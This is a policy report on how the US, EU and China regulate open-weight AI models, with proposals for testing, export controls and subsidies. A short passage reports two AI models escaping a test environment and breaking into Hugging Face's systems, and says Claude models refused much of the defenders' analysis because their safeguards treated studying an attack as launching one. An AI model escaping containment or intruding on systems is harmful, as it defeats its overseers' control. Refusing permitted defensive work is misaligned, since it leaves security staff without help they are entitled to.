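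The result is zero by design because the code blocks any command that breaks one of its rules, whichever model wrote it. It should therefore hold for open-weight models too, although the team did not test any. The result does not show that the rules cover every way to damage a real instrument, and someone at the laboratory has to write new rules when the equipment changes.

Tripathi and colleagues labelled each of their test tasks by the worst result a wrong action could have: no harm, wasted computing time, lost time on the X-ray beam or damaged equipment. Other laboratories could use similar labels to decide when an agent needs approval. For example, an agent might be free to rerun a calculation but need a person's approval before any movement that could break something.

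The agent used real data to calibrate a detector about 900 millimetres from the sample. Its distance estimates stayed within 0.02 millimetres across a series of measurements, and the system rejected two physically impossible calibrations.

Refinement, a later stage of the analysis, is harder to check. Software adjusts a model of a crystal's structure until it fits the data, starting from a structure the agent chooses. The software can report success while returning almost the same values it started with, so proof that it ran does not show that the data determined the answer. A scientist can test this by repeating the fit from a different starting structure. If the two fits give different answers, at least one of them depends too much on its starting structure.

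## How are governments regulating open-weight models?

As of early December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China had no general ban on publishing model weights. US officials ask developers to voluntarily submit their strongest closed models for testing. The request does not cover open-weight models. EU law requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. China's government encourages open release but has begun to consider limits on the best models.

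Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that existing rules are not equipped for releases that nobody can undo.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

US policy on open weights was cautious before 2026. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued export controls for the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule four months later.

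On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence to release models.

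The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order therefore does little about the biological risks that worry many scientists.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Some US officials wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes several plans from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and drafted rules based on its powers over supply chains. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who favored light regulation stopped all of these plans, but some of those officials had left by the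 time K3 launched.

Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to train K3. Moonshot denied it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that the dates make the accusation doubtful. Because of the government's export order in June, customers had used Fable 5 for only about 18 days in total when K3 appeared. Moonshot could still have used outputs from older Claude models.

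Senior officials then spent weeks debating options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* adds to the list a national emergency declaration, warning letters from intelligence agencies and compulsory disclosure. It calls the blacklist puzzling, because export controls normally limit what American companies sell abroad, not what they download.

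The ban on agreements between Moonshot and US cloud hosts would probably have affected scientists most, because most laboratories can only rent K3 and would have lost access to it. Anyone with enough hardware, including criminals, could still have downloaded the weights and run the model.

Technology companies organised quickly against a ban. Nvidia and 24 others signed a public letter on 24 July. None of the 25 companies sold access to a closed frontier model, according to James (2026) in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. According to a later essay in Lawfare, the letter had more than 230 signatories. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their competition.

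The New York Times reported that the closed developers OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, but OpenAI later signed the industry letter. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights but supported measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Each side had money at stake. Restrictions would remove cheap competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs an open-weight model.

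An incident the same month gave opponents of a ban a practical argument. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the site's staff asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the attack, the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that the staff then used a compressed version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which they could run themselves.

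This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse. It is weaker evidence that they need access to Chinese models in particular, since an equally capable American open-weight model would have worked too. A trusted access scheme for security teams might also have helped if it had approved Hugging Face before the attack.

### The August framework

On 4 August officials showed AI companies the voluntary testing framework that Trump's order had called for. The framework leaves out open-weight models and says it does not restrict them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told the companies they might add open-weight models later. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, says a jump in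 an open-weight model's abilities could lead to a review.

The White House kept the framework's text secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that officials might need to classify the tests but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). A university that wants to release its own model therefore cannot read the rules that exempt it.

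The exemption removes testing from the releases where it could help most, since developers cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. Tests of closed models may partly make up for this. Ergo was about six months behind the closed leader when Amazon released it, so the government could already have tested stronger closed models. But those tests would not have covered what Ergo can do after someone has removed its safeguards.

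Exempting open models also helps Chinese developers, who make most of the best open models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a few companies with closed models dominating AI more than Chinese competition. Still, open weights did not become an official priority. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted that they were not among the 15 technologies the White House listed as critical that month.

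### Procurement, disclosure and the September summit

Since August, US restrictions have focused on what the government buys and uses. On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers third-party products built with DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions. A biologist at a federal health agency would need one to keep using DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the order does not apply to a private university's own computers.

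Congress is considering wider bans. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes the China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October. It would bar federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would keep models from ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, out of the Defense Department. Neither was law when Zhou wrote in mid-October.

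The defence bill also covers "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model. A laboratory that fine-tuned Kimi K3 on its own protocols would have made a derivative model, and a laboratory that used K3's answers to train a small model from another family probably would have too. The word "substantially" makes some cases hard to decide. Thomson Reuters, for example, says it has "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses, but there is no agreed way to measure how much of the original remains.

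In November, Trump administration officials discussed requiring US companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use. The aim was to discourage use without a ban, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Under the proposal, Airbnb would have to state on its website that it uses Qwen for customer service. The government itself used an Alibaba model on one of its websites to let people search proposed regulations.

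Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at the White House in September. Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

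Neither measure limits the release of weights. Before a further meeting planned for 18–19 November in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could help with open-weight models because both governments could test the same weights and compare results.

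### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It has lighter rules for open-source models. Their developers do not have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint an EU representative. They must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

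To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, information about its architecture and instructions for using it, under a licence that lets others use, change and share the model freely. Guidelines from the European Commission, which enforces these rules, exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Kimi K3's licence requires one for some large businesses, so K3 probably doesn't qualify. Qwen3.6 27B is much more likely to qualify because it uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

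The exemptions don't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for potential serious harm on a large scale. Openness can replace some paperwork because outsiders can inspect the weights, but it doesn't reduce the harm a very capable model could cause.

The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate of training computation is

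C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Developers now often train large models on at least that much text, so it very probably counts. Ergo, with 55 billion active parameters, would need about 30 trillion tokens and could fall on either side. Reflection's Beam, with 23 billion, would need about 72 trillion and probably falls below, though later stages of training count too.

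This measure can leave out capable open-weight models, because a developer can build a mixture-of-experts model with relatively little computation and stay below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model, but it has to notice the danger first, preferably before the weights are released.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The risks they must assess include biological ones. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and the Commission also uses it to judge companies that choose another method.

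GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that the rules leave developers too much discretion. Developers use different methods, baselines and report formats, so regulators struggle to compare their results. Developers also examine the standard public versions of their models more consistently than the versions they offer through trusted access, which may have weaker safeguards. Regulators see little of how developers respond when they discover a new biological risk.

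GovAI makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting uplift and a specified response for each capability threshold. Both would be especially useful for open-weight models. If Moonshot and Amazon reported uplift against the same baseline, a regulator could compare K3.1 Pro with Ergo. Agreeing in advance that a model that reaches a certain threshold will not have its weights published would also leave less room for argument on launch day. GovAI also calls for monitoring after release, but this would do little about private copies.

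These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, have it withdrawn or recalled, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing or recalling an open-weight model could stop European hosts from offering it but would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

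The Act will have little direct effect on most laboratories. It exempts models made solely for scientific research, and under the Commission's guidelines, a group that fine-tunes someone else's model usually takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning K3 on a few thousand protocols would use a tiny fraction of that. The Act is more likely to affect scientists indirectly, if a foreign developer bars European users because it finds compliance too burdensome, as Meta did in its licence for Llama 4.

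### Support and limits in China

China's leaders have promoted open models as a way to gain influence. On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, Xi told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China reported. The policy has had results, with Chinese open models overtaking American ones in global downloads for the first time. Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads over the past year and American ones for 15.8%, according to a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face.

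*中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports the government's latest plans. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, from its data and computing power to its use. Developers would have to manage risks more actively and disclose incidents and flaws. Wang also promised transition periods, test zones with lighter rules, and continued support for open development under the five-year plan that runs to 2030.

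Despite Wang's promise of support, Chinese companies may not keep publishing their best models, given the Commerce Ministry's talks with developers in July and the draft export controls of October. Officials could combine support with limits by continuing to encourage the release of most models and reviewing the strongest. Standards for a model's whole life cycle would give them a natural point for that review, just before a developer publishes the weights.

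China already screens models before developers offer them to the Chinese public, but mainly for political content. A company must show the internet regulator that its model meets the state's rules on information. A model can pass this check and still answer dangerous questions about viruses, as DeepSeek V3.1's results on BioTIER suggest.

### Will developers keep releasing weights?

Several companies have good commercial reasons to continue. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and it has invested about $800 million in Reflection, according to Zhou. Amazon can charge customers for hosting Ergo. Moonshot can charge large hosts for the right to offer its models.

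Companies that only build models have a harder time. Investors worry about paying for a product that anyone can host, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some American developers have struggled to raise money. Brookings says these companies can earn income in other ways, such as adapting a model for a customer or selling agents built on it, but that they still receive far less venture capital than OpenAI and Anthropic.

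Some people worry that free models instead discourage investment in better ones. If a rival publishes a comparable model within a few months, the developer of a closed model has little time to earn back its training costs. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that this worry rests on a misunderstanding of how markets create value. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to release stronger models since K3 appeared, so any discouragement has not stopped them.

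Developers in many countries therefore seem likely to keep releasing small and medium-sized open models. The supply of the best open models is less secure because it depends on a few Chinese companies and on what their government allows. A developer could also keep publishing weights but wait longer to do so. If Moonshot had waited six months instead of twelve days to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the lag on release day would have been almost eight months instead of about two. Scientists would still have received the model, but anyone who wanted to run a leading agent on private data would have had to use an older one.

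### Comparing the main proposals

| Proposal | Weights already downloaded | Foreign developers | Cost to ordinary scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before market access | No effect on private copies, though hosts could drop the model | Reaches those who want customers or hosts in the country | Delays, and loss of models whose developers refuse the tests |
| Export controls | No effect | Reaches those who depend on controlled chips or closed models | Identity checks, and problems for foreign colleagues |
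| Procurement rules | Removes copies from government systems | Costs them sales but does not bind them | High for government scientists, low for most others |
| Funding safer open models | No effect | No direct effect, but gives their users an alternative | None directly, since taxpayers pay |
| International agreement | No effect | Reaches those in countries that join | Depends on the terms, probably some delay |

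An article in Just Security proposes testing every capable model for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before anyone can sell it in the United States. The government could run the tests, supervise approved auditors or let an industry body do the work. Foreign developers would have little basis for calling this discrimination if American developers faced the same tests, and China already requires foreign companies to get its approval. An essay in Tech Policy Press similarly opposes a ban on open models but argues against exempting them from efforts to reduce risk.

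For open-weight models, the tests would have to cover versions with their refusals removed, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. Just Security suggests withdrawing a model if a flaw appears later, which would work much better for closed models. A 30-day test starting at launch would have delayed Moonshot's release of the K3 weights by only 19 days and the K3.1 Pro weights by 18. But a month is too short for a laboratory trial of biological uplift.

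Export controls can do almost nothing to restrict weights that are already public. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still work if applied at the right points. The obvious candidates are the chips that developers need for training, access to closed models whose outputs they could copy, and the weights themselves before publication. Chip controls directly affect foreign developers, but smugglers have still taken Nvidia chips to China.

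Companies can guard some of these points without a new law. In October Anthropic introduced defences against distillation. It said they reduced the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90–99%, which means that someone trying to copy a model would need 10 to 100 times as many requests to get the same amount of text. Anthropic acknowledged that the measures could also disrupt legitimate users. These might include laboratories that send large batches of similar requests.

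Controls on open-weight models would hurt scientists much more. An essay in Just Security points out that developers would have to check who was downloading a model, which would end open access but do little to prevent domestic misuse. Badly designed controls can also make people less safe. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that existing rules against the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. This could happen, for example, if a developer needed a licence before a foreign biologist could help test its model.

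Procurement rules are the easiest for a government to enforce, because it controls its own computers. They can reduce the risk that an agency comes to depend on a foreign supplier or runs a model with a hidden fault, but they do nothing to stop a hacker or a would-be bioterrorist from misusing the same weights. They can also hurt scientists outside government if software companies drop Chinese models from all their products to keep federal customers.

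Hedlin would rather pay developers to build safer open models than restrict the existing ones. The government would promise a fixed sum for any American open-weight model that met set standards of performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. If a developer expects to spend C, has a probability p of meeting the standards, and would earn R from customers if it did, a promised payment of A makes the project worthwhile when

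p(A + R) > C.

The promise would have to exceed $800 million for a model that costs $1 billion, has an even chance of success and would earn $1.2 billion if it succeeds. Hedlin thinks the whole programme would need tens of billions of dollars. He also suggests that closed developers could sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their outputs, and that agencies could give preference to secure American open models.

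Scientists would gain most from this proposal, because they would get better models without new restrictions. An essay in Just Security expects universities and governments that cannot rely on closed systems to build on open models whatever the United States does, so the quality of the available open models matters. The safety benefit is less certain, because a malicious user can ignore the safer model and keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro, and data filtering is still unproven in large models.

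Of the proposals, only an international agreement could cover both American and Chinese developers before they publish their models. Just Security suggests a neutral technical agency whose test results all governments would accept. Hedlin argues that the United States would negotiate more credibly if it had leading open-weight models of its own, because the same limits would then bind both sides. Otherwise, China could dismiss any American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry.

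Such an agreement would be easier to verify after a model's release than during its development. Anyone can see that a company has published weights, and a foreign laboratory can test them within days, but checking what a company trains in private would require inspections that neither government has offered. However, testing after release would find violations only once the weights were public, so the two governments would have to exchange test results beforehand, which means letting a rival examine a model while it is still secret.
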